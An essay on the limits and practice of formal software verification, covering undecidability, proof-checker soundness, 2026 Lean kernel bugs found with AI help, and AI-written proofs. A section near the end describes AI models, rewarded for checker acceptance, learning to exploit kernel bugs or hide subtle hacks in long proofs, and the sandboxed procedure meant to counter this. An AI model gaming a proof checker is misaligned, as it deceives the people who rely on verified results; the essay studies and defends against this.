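Hoare's rules turn a claim about a program into statements about numbers. For his division program, with the invariant x = r + y × q, they leave three statements to prove:

- **At the start:** x = x + y × 0.
- **On each pass:** if x = r + y × q and y ≤ r, then x = (r − y) + y × (q + 1).
- **At the end:** if x = r + y × q and r < y, then the postcondition holds, which says the same thing.

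Engineers call these statements verification conditions. None of them mentions a program, and all three are easy algebra.

In 1978 the computer scientist Stephen Cook proved that, for a simple programming language, Hoare's rules are complete *relative to* arithmetic. This means that the rules could prove every true claim of the form P {Q} R if someone could look up whether any given statement about whole numbers is true.

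The main difficulty is showing that every loop has an invariant strong enough for the proof. The statement "these values can arise from a permitted starting state after some number of passes" is always such an invariant. It is true at the start, each pass preserves it, and it describes exactly the values that occur. It refers to the loop's whole history, but a formula of ordinary arithmetic can express it because Gödel had shown how to encode a list of numbers as a single number.

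Cook's theorem shows that a true claim about a program it covers can lack a proof only if some true statement about numbers lacks one. It does not provide a method for verifying programs, since no algorithm can decide which statements about numbers are true. Nor does it extend to every programming language. In 1979 Edmund Clarke showed that no Hoare-style system can be complete in Cook's sense for languages with some combinations of features, including recursive procedures that take other procedures as arguments.

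For a program with fixed memory and a fixed range of inputs, a record of checking every case would be a proof. The obstacle is therefore the proof's length, not incompleteness. Gödel pointed out in 1936 that a stronger logic can sometimes shorten a long proof enormously.

### Statements known to be unprovable

Gödel's unprovable sentences have no mathematical interest of their own. Logicians have since found more natural examples, and the best known is about a process that a short program can carry out.

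Each sequence starts with a number written in base 2, with the exponents also in base 2. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1, the second replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for an extremely long time. The number of steps before it reaches 0 has more than 121 million digits.

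Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. His proof replaces the base with an infinite number, ω. The 4 becomes ω^ω, the 26 becomes 2ω² + 2ω + 2, and the 41 becomes 2ω² + 2ω + 1. Changing the base doesn't affect these infinite numbers, and each subtraction makes them smaller. They cannot decrease forever, so the sequence must reach 0. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, cannot prove Goodstein's theorem.

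Peano arithmetic can prove that the sequence ends for any particular starting number, but not that it ends for every starting number. It can also prove that the sequence ends for all 64-bit starting numbers at once, because that proof needs only a limited range of Goodstein's infinite numbers.

Stronger systems have natural unprovable statements too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these examples:

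| Axioms | A statement they cannot prove |
|---|---|
| Peano arithmetic | Every Goodstein sequence reaches 0 |
| Strong parts of second-order arithmetic, which covers numbers and sets of numbers | Kruskal's theorem about orderings of finite trees |
| All of second-order arithmetic | A theorem of Harvey Friedman's about Borel sets, which are built up from simple sets of points |
| ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory | Every projective set, a broader kind than Borel sets, has a well-defined size |

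Second-order arithmetic is more than enough for ordinary algebra and analysis. The logic most people use in Isabelle is stronger than that, though weaker than ZFC. Lean's is stronger than ZFC, as Mario Carneiro showed in 2019, and Rocq's is comparable once users add the usual axioms of classical mathematics. Proofs about programs mostly use induction on numbers, lists and trees. All three systems handle this easily, and they can also prove Goodstein's theorem.

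Even ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot settle whether some programs stop, but people designed those programs for that purpose. In 2023, Johannes Riebel described one such program, a Turing machine with 745 states that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and stops if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does. ZFC therefore cannot determine the 745th Busy Beaver number, the largest number of steps that any machine with 745 states takes before stopping.

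Much smaller machines have so far been manageable. In 2024 an online collaboration determined the fifth Busy Beaver number, 47,176,870, with a Rocq proof covering about 181 million machines. Every five-state machine that runs forever can be proved to do so. These machines are much simpler than real software, but nobody chose them for being easy to analyse.

### The nearest cases in software

Engineers do meet one mild kind of unprovable statement. In Rocq, one function might add 0 to its input and another might return its input unchanged. Rocq can prove that they agree on every number, but without an extra axiom it cannot prove that they are the same function. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, assume the axiom. Others avoid the problem by claiming only that the functions agree on every input.

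Kruskal's theorem also has a use in software. Some compilers and theorem provers simplify expressions by applying rules repeatedly, and their developers want to prove that this process always stops. A standard method orders expressions so that each rule makes them smaller, and Kruskal's theorem guarantees that no expression can keep getting smaller forever. However, proofs about particular sets of rules do not need the theorem's full strength. Logicians have shown that the most common orderings of this kind need only much weaker axioms than the theorem itself.

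Verifying programs that process logical languages comes closer to running into unprovable statements. System F is a small programming language in which every program stops, as Jean-Yves Girard proved in 1972. Proving that an interpreter for System F always finishes requires Girard's theorem, which Lean, Rocq and Isabelle can prove but second-order arithmetic cannot. No consistent proof assistant can prove the corresponding theorem about its own full language, because that would prove its own consistency.

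This last case is a real limit that arose in useful software, but it concerns what a proof assistant can prove about itself. There seems to be no known case of a payroll system, flight controller or operating system whose correctness is unprovable in the logic its engineers used.

### A primality test that waited 50 years for its proof

An engineer who cannot find a proof usually cannot tell whether one exists. For example, in 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers whose correctness depended on an unproved conjecture.

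A primality test for an odd number n starts by writing n − 1 as 2^s × d, with d odd. The next step is to choose a number a, called the base, that is not divisible by n, and compute the remainder when a^d is divided by n. This remainder is the first in a list of s numbers, and each later number is the remainder when the square of the previous one is divided by n. If n is prime, the list either starts with 1 or contains n − 1, so if neither is true, n is not prime.

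Some numbers that are not prime pass for some bases. For example, 2,047, which is 23 × 89, passes with base 2 but fails with base 3. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, every odd number n that is not prime fails for some base no larger than 2(ln n)², a limit that Eric Bach published in 1990. In that case, a program that tries every base up to this limit always gives the right answer. For a 2,048-bit number, that means about four million bases.

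The proof for Miller's test needs the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a family of functions called the Dirichlet L-functions. The ordinary hypothesis is not enough because it covers only one related function, the zeta function. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that some results in computing were proved only by assuming the generalised version.

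On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of both versions, which he had developed with the company's AI model Claude. Lean's developers and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's mathematical library, certified the proof of the ordinary hypothesis in their joint statement, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also checked the generalised theorem, which Miller's test relies on, and that it covers all Dirichlet L-functions. The theorem does not cover broader families of functions, but Miller's test does not need them.

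The correctness of Miller's test therefore no longer depends on an unproved assumption. In RMF24's *Czy AI pomogła rozwiązać jedną z największych zagadek matematyki?*, the mathematician James McKee notes that many other results that depended on the generalised hypothesis also become theorems.

The lack of a proof had caused few practical problems. Engineers who needed speed used Rabin's randomized version. Since 2002 they have also had a slower method that always gives the right answer without relying on a conjecture. Computer searches had already shown that the first 12 primes are enough as bases for 64-bit numbers.

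### The Collatz loop

Another short program still has no proof that it always stops:

```
method Collatz(start: int)
  requires start >= 1
{
  var n := start;
  while n != 1 {
    if n % 2 == 0 { n := n / 2; } else { n := 3 * n + 1; }
  }
}
```

The Collatz conjecture is that the loop reaches 1 from every positive integer. Starting from 27, it climbs to 9,232 and reaches 1 after 111 steps. The conjecture is still open, and nobody knows whether it is provable from the usual axioms. In 1972 John Conway proved that no algorithm can settle every question of this general type, but his result does not show that the Collatz conjecture is unprovable.

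Some claims about the program are easy to prove. If the loop ends, n is 1, because that is the condition for leaving it. This is all that Hoare's notation would require of it. Whether the loop always ends depends on which numbers the program can represent:

| Arithmetic | Starting values | Does the loop always reach 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited integers | All positive integers | Unknown |
| Unlimited integers | 64-bit, about 1.8 × 10^19 | Yes, by computer search |
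| Unlimited integers | 128-bit, about 3.4 × 10^38 | Unknown, and too many to search |
| 64-bit, wrapping around to zero | 64-bit | No |
| 128-bit, wrapping around to zero | 128-bit | No |

By 2025, David Bařina's computer search had checked every starting value below 2^71. Checking all 128-bit values would take about 10^17 times as much work, unless someone found a better method.

With wraparound, the 64-bit version loops forever if it starts at 6,148,914,691,236,517,205, which is (2^64 − 1)/3. This number is odd, so the program multiplies it by 3 and adds 1, giving exactly 2^64, which wraps around to 0. Zero is even, and half of zero is zero, so the value never changes again. The same thing happens in the 128-bit version when it starts at (2^128 − 1)/3. Two lines of algebra are enough to find this counterexample, although no computer could search all the 128-bit starting values.

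An engineer who needed this loop in a product would probably limit the number of steps and return an error when the program reached the limit. The program would then provably stop, and users would still get the right result for every number anyone has tried. This works because few users need a program to handle every integer.

### Undecidable questions inside the solvers

Undecidability has more effect on the tools themselves. The SMT solver behind a tool such as Dafny may prove a verification condition, find a counterexample, return "unknown" or run out of time. If the condition involves only addition and comparison of whole numbers, as it does for Max, the solver has a method that always works in principle. Three common features of programs lead to conditions for which it has no such method.

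**Multiplication of variables.** In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no general method can determine whether an equation built from addition and multiplication has a solution in whole numbers. In two easy examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, x² + y² = 2 has four whole-number solutions and x² + y² = 3 has none. Other equations are much harder. In 2019 Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found three whole numbers whose cubes add up to 42. Each has 17 digits, and the search took more than a million hours of computing time.

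Even Hoare's division program contains the product y × q, so its verification conditions belong to the undecidable theory of integer arithmetic with multiplication. A solver can still prove them by expanding y × (q + 1) and cancelling terms. The theory of real numbers is decidable, but deciding a statement in it can take far too long. Statements about 64-bit integers are also decidable, but a solver that can find two factors of any given number would break some widely used encryption.

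To specify that a program sorts a list, an engineer has to say that *every* element is at most as large as the next. In 1936 Alonzo Church proved that first-order logic, which includes such statements, is undecidable. A thorough search will eventually find a proof if the conclusion follows from the premises, but it may never end if the conclusion doesn't follow, so tools are especially likely to run out of time on incorrect programs. When the statements also involve arithmetic with multiplication, even a true one may have no proof.

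Solvers usually handle a premise about every item of some kind by applying it only to items that already appear in the problem. Suppose one premise is that every person's mother is older than that person, and the solver applies it whenever someone's age appears. If Ann's age appears, the solver adds the fact that Ann's mother is older than Ann. That fact mentions her mother's age, so the solver adds the same fact about Ann's grandmother and mother, and so on forever. Engineers prevent such loops by restricting when the solver may apply each premise, but if the restriction is too tight, the solver can miss an easy proof.

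In a linked list, each item points to the next. A programmer may want to prove that the program can reach a given item from the start by following these pointers. First-order logic cannot express this using only the relation between each item and the next.

No first-order formula can express "b is reachable from a". If one could, we could add to it the infinitely many statements "b is not a", "b is not one step from a", "b is not two steps from a", and so on. Any finite number of these statements can be true together with the formula, since b can be further down a long list. The compactness theorem of first-order logic implies that the formula and all the statements can then be true together. But b would then be reachable from a without being any finite number of steps away, which is impossible.

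Lean, Rocq and Isabelle can express reachability because their logics can refer to arbitrary sets. An item b in a list is reachable from an item a if b belongs to every set that contains a and also contains the item after each of its members. Users of simpler tools often add a sequence, solely for the proof, that records the list's items in order. They then have to prove that the sequence still matches the list after every change.

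Verifying loops also takes human help. Cook's theorem guarantees that a suitable invariant exists, but no algorithm can find one for every correct program. Dafny can infer some simple facts about loops, and the programmer has to provide the rest. Much of the practical burden of undecidability is supplying these invariants and other hints.

### How often automatic tools succeed

An annual competition for automatic verifiers, SV-COMP, measures how well tools do without such help. In 2026 it ran 61 verifiers on 36,402 tasks involving C programs. Each task asks whether a program has a certain property, such as always stopping or never using memory incorrectly. A tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory for each task. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report these results for the medal winner that solved the most tasks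 in each category:

| Category | Tasks | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 4,145 | 3,834 | 92% |
| Termination | 2,146 | 1,780 | 83% |
| Integer overflow | 8,218 | 6,700 | 82% |
| Concurrency | 3,124 | 2,513 | 80% |
| Reachability of an error | 14,375 | 8,053 | 56% |
| Software systems | 4,394 | 1,920 | 44% |
| All C tasks | 36,402 | 21,632 | 59% |

The best tool on this measure therefore left 41 per cent of the C tasks unsolved. Other tools solved some of these, so the share that no tool solved must be smaller, but the results do not include it. A task also counted as unsolved if the tool's answer was correct but the rules required supporting evidence and no other tool could confirm it.

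Termination is the standard example of an undecidable problem, yet tools did better on it than on most other categories. They did much worse on code taken from real systems, such as device drivers. The hardest set came from an Intel module that protects virtual machines. In the SV-COMP (2026) scores, the best tool earned 71 of a possible 1,014 points on it, and most earned none. This may be partly because these tasks use a newly introduced function that not every tool supports.

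A task that one tool fails to solve can be easy for another. On tasks about linked lists, UAutomizer, the overall winner, scored only 22 points out of 240, while PredatorHP, an older tool specialised in such data, scored 220. These differences suggest that many failures come from the method a tool uses rather than from a limit on what can be proved.

The competition cannot show how common unprovable statements are, because every task has a known answer. Organisers would have had to leave out any program whose behaviour nobody could determine. The results also do not separate failures caused by undecidability from those caused by limited time or memory. C integers have a fixed size, so many of the questions could be decided with enough time and memory. With either kind of failure, an engineer sees only that the tool ran for 15 minutes and gave no answer.

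The tools rarely gave wrong answers. UAutomizer solved 16,550 tasks, raised seven false alarms and wrongly declared three faulty programs correct. The scoring encourages caution, since a correct proof earns two points, a wrong one loses 32, and returning no answer scores zero.

### Proofs that stop working

Because solvers rely on rules of thumb, a proof that once succeeded can fail after a change that should not affect it. Renaming a variable or reordering some definitions, for example, can make an unrelated proof run out of time. The program is still correct, but the solver has taken a different path through its search. Researchers call this proof instability.

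In 2023 Yi Zhou, Bryan Parno and colleagues used a tool called Mariposa to study instability in SMT solvers. They took the questions that six large verification projects had sent to solvers and made many altered copies of each by renaming symbols, shuffling the order of statements or changing the solver's random seed, without affecting the meaning. They counted a question as unstable if the solver succeeded on some copies but failed on a significant share of the others. Only a few per cent of questions were unstable, though the share varied by project and solver.

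A few per cent can still be a serious nuisance. Suppose a project has 5,000 proofs, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing after an unrelated change. On average, five proofs will fail after every such change, and someone has to find out whether the program or the solver is at fault. With 50 changes a week, that averages 250 failures a week.

The same group later found that most of the information sent to the solver was irrelevant to the proof, and that removing some of it stabilised many of the unstable questions. Developers can also break a proof into smaller steps, or find fragile proofs early by using Dafny's option to repeat a proof with different random seeds. Lean and Rocq can store a completed proof, which the kernel can recheck without any search. But these proofs may also need repair if the program or the library changes.

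Undecidability contributes to instability by ruling out a method that always works, but it is only part of the explanation. Solvers for decidable problems, such as SAT, can also take a second on one version of a question and an hour on another, because decidability does not guarantee a method that is always quick.

### What would change this assessment

On present evidence, unprovable statements hardly affect ordinary software verification, but undecidability and the resources that verification requires together slow it considerably. The first conclusion could be overturned by a single program that people wrote for a practical purpose, with a specification they needed, if its correctness were shown to be unprovable in Lean or in set theory. Such an example would matter less if a small change, such as limiting the inputs or the number of steps, made the program's correctness provable. A proof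 that the Collatz conjecture is independent of set theory would be a remarkable mathematical result, but it would affect few engineers.

Programs built to defeat a particular verifier would not count, since the theorems about universal verifiers already guarantee that they exist.

The most useful evidence about undecidability would come from a study of failed proofs in real projects. Researchers could take correct programs that automatic tools failed to verify and give experts time to write invariants and other hints. If the experts proved nearly all of the programs correct, that would confirm that undecidability mainly adds labour. If a large share remained unproved after years of effort by both people and AI systems, the case that undecidability blocks useful verification would be much stronger.

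## Can a proof checker be trusted if it cannot prove itself sound?

Every proof in Lean or Rocq depends on a kernel, a program that can have bugs like any other. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out proving the kernel correct with the same proof assistant. A Lean proof that the kernel never accepts a false statement would imply that it never accepts 0 = 1, and so that Lean is consistent, which Lean cannot prove unless it is inconsistent.

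A system's proof that it is consistent would be poor evidence in any case. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency. A Lean proof that Lean is consistent would therefore give no reassurance to someone who doubted Lean.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, limits what a formal system can prove about its own soundness, even for a single statement. For any system T to which Gödel's theorem applies and any statement P, T can express the claim "if T proves P, then P is true", but it can prove this claim only if it already proves P.

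The theorem follows from Gödel's in four steps:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true".
2. Make a new system U by adding "P is false" to the axioms of T. U can then conclude that T does not prove P.
3. If T does not prove P, adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. So U has in effect proved that U is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, U must then be inconsistent. That means "P is false" contradicts the axioms of T, so T proves P.

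Löb's theorem implies that Lean can prove "if Lean proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself. This limit does not affect anyone who has a Lean proof of the conjecture, because the kernel can check that proof directly. It matters when someone has to rely on proofs that do not exist yet.

### An agent that builds its successor

An AI system that replaces itself with a better version would be in that position. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, consider an agent that takes an action only after proving that the action will achieve its goal. The agent could build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same logic. It cannot list everything the successor will do, so it needs a general argument:

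- The successor acts only when it has proved that an action achieves the goal.
- Whatever the successor proves is true.
- Therefore every action the successor takes achieves the goal.

The agent can establish the first premise by reading the successor's code. It cannot prove the second, by Löb's theorem, because that premise covers statements the agent has not proved. An agent that insists on proof would therefore refuse to build a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

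An agent could build a successor that reasons in a weaker logic than its own. For example, T₁ could be some logic T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ could extend T₁ in the same way, and so on up to T₅. An agent that uses T₅ can trust a successor that uses T₄, which can trust one that uses T₃. But after five replacements the agent has only T₀ and can approve no further successor of this kind. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe some ways to avoid this weakening, each with drawbacks.

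In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a version of the missing premise in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. Their tool lets a user move from "this logic proves P" to P itself, assuming that a certain enormous set exists, which higher-order logic cannot prove. For systems that repeatedly replace themselves, the paper assumes an infinite series of ever larger sets.

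Löb's theorem limits what the agent can prove, but the people who deploy it do not have to follow its rule. They could require every successor to submit each proof to one fixed kernel before acting. They would then rely on the kernel and its logic, as users of Lean do now, and they could have other reasons for trusting both.

### Proving a checker correct with outside help

Engineers avoid Gödel's theorem in a similar way to Fallenstein and Kumar, by proving a checker correct in a stronger theory or under a stated assumption. In *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison did this for HOL Light, whose kernel is only a few hundred lines long. He used the full logic to prove that the logic without its axiom of infinity is consistent, and he proved the full logic consistent by adding an axiom that a very large set exists. His proofs left out the rules for introducing new definitions,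 and they covered a mathematical description of the kernel rather than the code that the computer runs.

Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2022) later closed both gaps with *Candle*, a version of HOL Light with a soundness proof that extends down to the machine code. The proof rules out both a mistake in the kernel and a compiler that mistranslates it. It still relies on HOL4, a description of the processor and an assumption about set theory.

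MetaRocq is a similar project for Rocq. Its developers proved correct a checker for a large part of Rocq's logic, assuming that every well-formed expression in that logic eventually finishes computing. They could not have proved this assumption in Rocq, because it implies that Rocq is consistent.

Mario Carneiro wrote a proof checker for Lean, called lean4lean, in Lean itself. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports proofs that parts of the checker are correct. The work exposed a soundness bug (an error that lets a checker accept a false statement), which the developers fixed.

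These projects still require trust, but they move it from a program to a mathematical assumption, which many people have studied for other reasons, and to whatever tool checked the correctness proof. This is worthwhile if programs are the more likely source of error.

### What failed in 2026

In 2026, people working with an AI model found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq, any one of which was enough to prove any statement, true or false.

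Lean's release notes of 22 July describe a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel. Such code could already make Lean accept a bad proof in cruder ways, so the bug added little danger. The comparator tool, which Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources, was not vulnerable.

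Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' postmortem, which explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel did not check one part of certain data type definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but it overlooked a wrong name in one kind of expression. The proof passed both checkers because it had an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that Lean's kernel did not check.

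On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel, because Carneiro had copied the kernel's treatment of data types. In their notes on the fix, Lean's developers acknowledge that the bug worked even against comparator, and advise people who may face malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

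The developers then searched the kernel for more bugs. Lean's release notes of 10 August list twelve changes, five of which fix definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five could get past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker.

In September the security company Trail of Bits described a flaw outside Lean's kernel, which its researchers had found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that one of Lean's text functions had a mathematical definition that didn't match its compiled program. For a single character at an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty text, while the program gave the whole text. Lean has an option to accept a compiled program's answer as part of a proof, so the researchers could combine the two answers to get a contradiction. They used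 it to write a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic had formalised in 13 million lines.

This flaw was easier to catch than the kernel bugs. When a proof uses the compiler option, Lean lists an extra axiom among the theorem's assumptions, so a reader can see from the list that the result depends on the compiler. Lean listed this axiom for the fake proof of Fermat's theorem. A memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that supports compiled programs, was also outside the kernel.

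The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, not just Lean. In 2026, AI let people find them faster.

### Seventeen million lines

Less than four months after the false disproof of Collatz, Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as Lean code. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives its length as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, which is more than any person can read. Hindustan Times reported that a machine-written version in ordinary mathematical language ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge considered that version unreadable and admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

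A week earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out four questions to ask of any proof that someone describes as verified in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* applies them to this one:

- **Is the statement right?** Alpöge did not write it. He used the one-line definition that was already in Mathlib.
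- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it. A separate rebuild, on an isolated machine with no network, reproduced the same 61.5 billion bytes, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.
- **Does it prove exactly that statement?** Comparator confirmed that it does. The main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof did not use the compiler option behind the September flaw.
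- **Does it exploit a bug in Lean?** This is the hardest question to answer, and the reason for using several kernels.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the checks. Nanoda accepted the complete proof in about 28 minutes, and another checker, con-leche, in just over three. Lean4lean accepted every file, but five of them only after he raised a limit on computing steps. The official kernel had accepted each file separately, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that its check of the whole exported proof was still running on 22 November.

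Checkers such as nanoda read an exported file that contains only the proof's logical steps. Lean source files can also contain programs that run while Lean reads them, and triggering the July bugs required such programs to send bad definitions to the kernel. The exported file leaves these programs out, but it can still contain a bad step that one of them put into the proof.

In a joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Lean's developers and the Mathlib Initiative say that con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, also come with proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. ENTER.CO credits nanoda with such a proof too, which is hard to reconcile with the bug that nanoda had in July. Gödel's theorem still applies to con-leche. If con-leche can accept everything that Lean's logic proves, no one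 can prove in Lean that it never accepts a contradiction, unless they add an assumption that Lean's logic cannot prove.

### How several kernels help

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reason for having kernels in several programming languages, which is that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. If three kernels each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing an honest mistake in a proof, and they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is one in a billion.

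Kernels are rarely that independent. Suppose there is also a one-in-ten-thousand chance that all three share a flaw, perhaps because their authors misread the same rule. The chance that all three miss the mistake is then about one in ten thousand, and adding more kernels with the same flaw would not reduce it. Lean4lean had such a flaw in July.

Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean checkers, gives an idea of how much the kernels vary. It had five checkers in February 2026 (Breitner, 2026, *Kernel Arena Update*). By late November it had 36 entries, including versions in COBOL and the typesetting language TeX, though some were variants of one program. Each was tested on 97 invalid proofs. Nine of the 36 accepted at least one, and the worst accepted six. Lean's official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche accepted none, but the test set includes flaws that developers already know about.

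Many of the entries also have a common origin. Lean Kernel Arena describes nanobruijn as a modified copy of nanoda for which Claude wrote all the changes, and lists sonanoda as another modified copy. AI agents using Claude Code wrote all of another checker, vow-lean-kernel, which accepted two of the invalid proofs, according to Lean Kernel Arena. If the same AI model writes both checkers and proofs, its misunderstandings of Lean's rules could end up in both.

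### Proofs that search for a weak checker

The calculation with three kernels assumed an honest mistake, which gets past a kernel only by luck. It does not apply to a capable model searching for anything the kernels will accept, because the model can study each kernel's source code, find a flaw in each, and exploit all the flaws in one proof.

The check then fails if every kernel has a flaw that the model can find. Suppose each kernel has a one-in-five chance of having such a flaw. If the flaws are independent and can be combined, the chance that the model can defeat all three kernels is one in 125, compared with one in a billion for the honest mistake. The false disproof of Collatz is a real case with two kernels. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the disproof appeared just after someone had reported the nanoda bug, but he could not rule out that his model had seen the report. Joachim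 Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that strong models had become able to find bugs like this, which would explain why several people found them at about the same time.

A model can learn to exploit a bug in a proof checker without intending to deceive anyone. Developers often train models on mathematics by rewarding them whenever a checker accepts a proof. This also rewards a model that stumbles on a bug, and exploiting the bug may be much easier than proving a difficult theorem. In an archived Lean community discussion, one user worried that AI trained this way would put subtle hacks into proofs too long for people to read.

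Lean's reference manual describes a procedure for high-risk scenarios, including "unaligned AI". Someone writes the theorem statement in an environment that the AI cannot touch. A tool called Comparator then builds the AI's proof in a sandbox, exports its logical steps, and checks them with both the official kernel and external checkers. The procedure depends on a trustworthy statement, so it would lose much of its value if the same AI wrote the statement.

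After a proof is published, it cannot change, but people can keep correcting the kernels and writing new ones. By the time Gopinathan reported the Lean bug, nanoda's developers had already fixed the bug in their own checker, so an up-to-date copy would not have accepted the disproof. Anyone can also recheck the Riemann proof with kernels that did not exist when Claude wrote it. Prize organisers could keep one checker secret so that nobody could tailor a proof to it.

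A hidden exploit in the Riemann proof is unlikely. It would have to work against the official kernel after the repairs of July and August, nanoda, lean4lean, and con-leche, which has a correctness proof. The known exploits were also short, and a model that had found one would not need 17 million lines, though that much code offers more places to hide one. unwire.hk reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft explaining the mathematical methods, so people can judge the argument without relying on a kernel. Sutherland put the chance of something odd at about zero.

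### Gödel or ordinary bugs

All the Lean failures of 2026 described above came from ordinary programming errors, such as a missing check or a compiled function that did not match its definition. The developers' postmortem attributes the Collatz case to the kernel's code, not to Lean's logic. Programmers could fix each error without changing what Lean can prove, and a complete correctness proof for the kernel would have exposed the errors in it. Gödel's theorem allows such a proof as long as it uses an assumption from outside Lean's logic.

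Gödel's theorem leaves open whether Lean's logic is consistent. Logicians have shown that it is consistent if and only if standard set theory remains consistent after adding infinitely many very large sets called inaccessible cardinals. Set theorists have worked with stronger assumptions for decades without finding a contradiction, which is evidence of consistency but not proof. Logicians have been wrong before. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in Gottlob Frege's logic, and in 1972 Jean-Yves Girard found one in an early version of the type theory that Lean and Rocq draw on.

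A contradiction in the logic would be worse than a bug in one respect, because every kernel that followed the rules correctly would accept it. Adding more kernels therefore wouldn't protect against a contradiction, but using a weaker logic would. Engineers could check many proofs about ordinary programs in systems far weaker than Lean. If someone found that inaccessible cardinals lead to a contradiction, mathematicians would have much work to redo, but a proof that a program sorts its input correctly would very probably still hold.

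## How much has AI reduced the cost of proving software correct?

A proof assistant's kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it, so engineers can leave the writing to AI. In the projects that have published comparisons, this has cut the time people spend on proofs by at least a factor of about four, and by far more in some cases. AI has saved much less time in deciding what to prove.

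### What seL4 and CompCert cost

Engineers usually measure other projects against the seL4 kernel. Verifying it took 20 person-years and about 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of C. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who verified it, estimated that about nine of those years went into tools and libraries and 11 into the proof itself. Designing and writing the kernel took only about two person-years. The team expected a second kernel of the same kind to take six person-years, since the tools would already exist.

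The ratio of proof to code depends on what people count. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives over 100,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of C, or roughly ten to one.

CompCert, the verified C compiler, took less effort per line. Xavier Leroy reported in 2009 that it had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. The compiler made up 14 per cent of those lines and its correctness proof 76 per cent, or five to six lines of proof per line of code.

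The two programs differ in how much their parts affect each other. A compiler translates a program in a series of passes, and engineers can prove each pass correct separately. In an operating-system kernel, almost any operation can disturb data that another operation relies on, so every operation has to preserve every invariant. A kernel with 100 operations and 150 invariants needs 15,000 such checks. Adding one more invariant requires another 100 checks, and some of them may fail and lead to yet another invariant. Much of the work on seL4 consisted of finding and checking invariants in this way.

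### From exercises to real systems

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (September 2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested whether language models could write a program together with a proof that it met a given specification. They collected 12,504 specifications and kept 10,868 after removing defective ones. Models had five attempts on most tasks and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. Off-the-shelf models solved 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and 27 per cent in Lean.

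The tasks were different, so these rates do not show that Lean is three times as hard as Dafny. Nearly two-thirds of the Lean tasks came from a collection not included in the Dafny and Verus sets. Dafny's solver also does much of the proving itself. The Lean figure is now largely outdated, since Yao's agent solved 95 per cent of a smaller set of Lean specifications in 2026.

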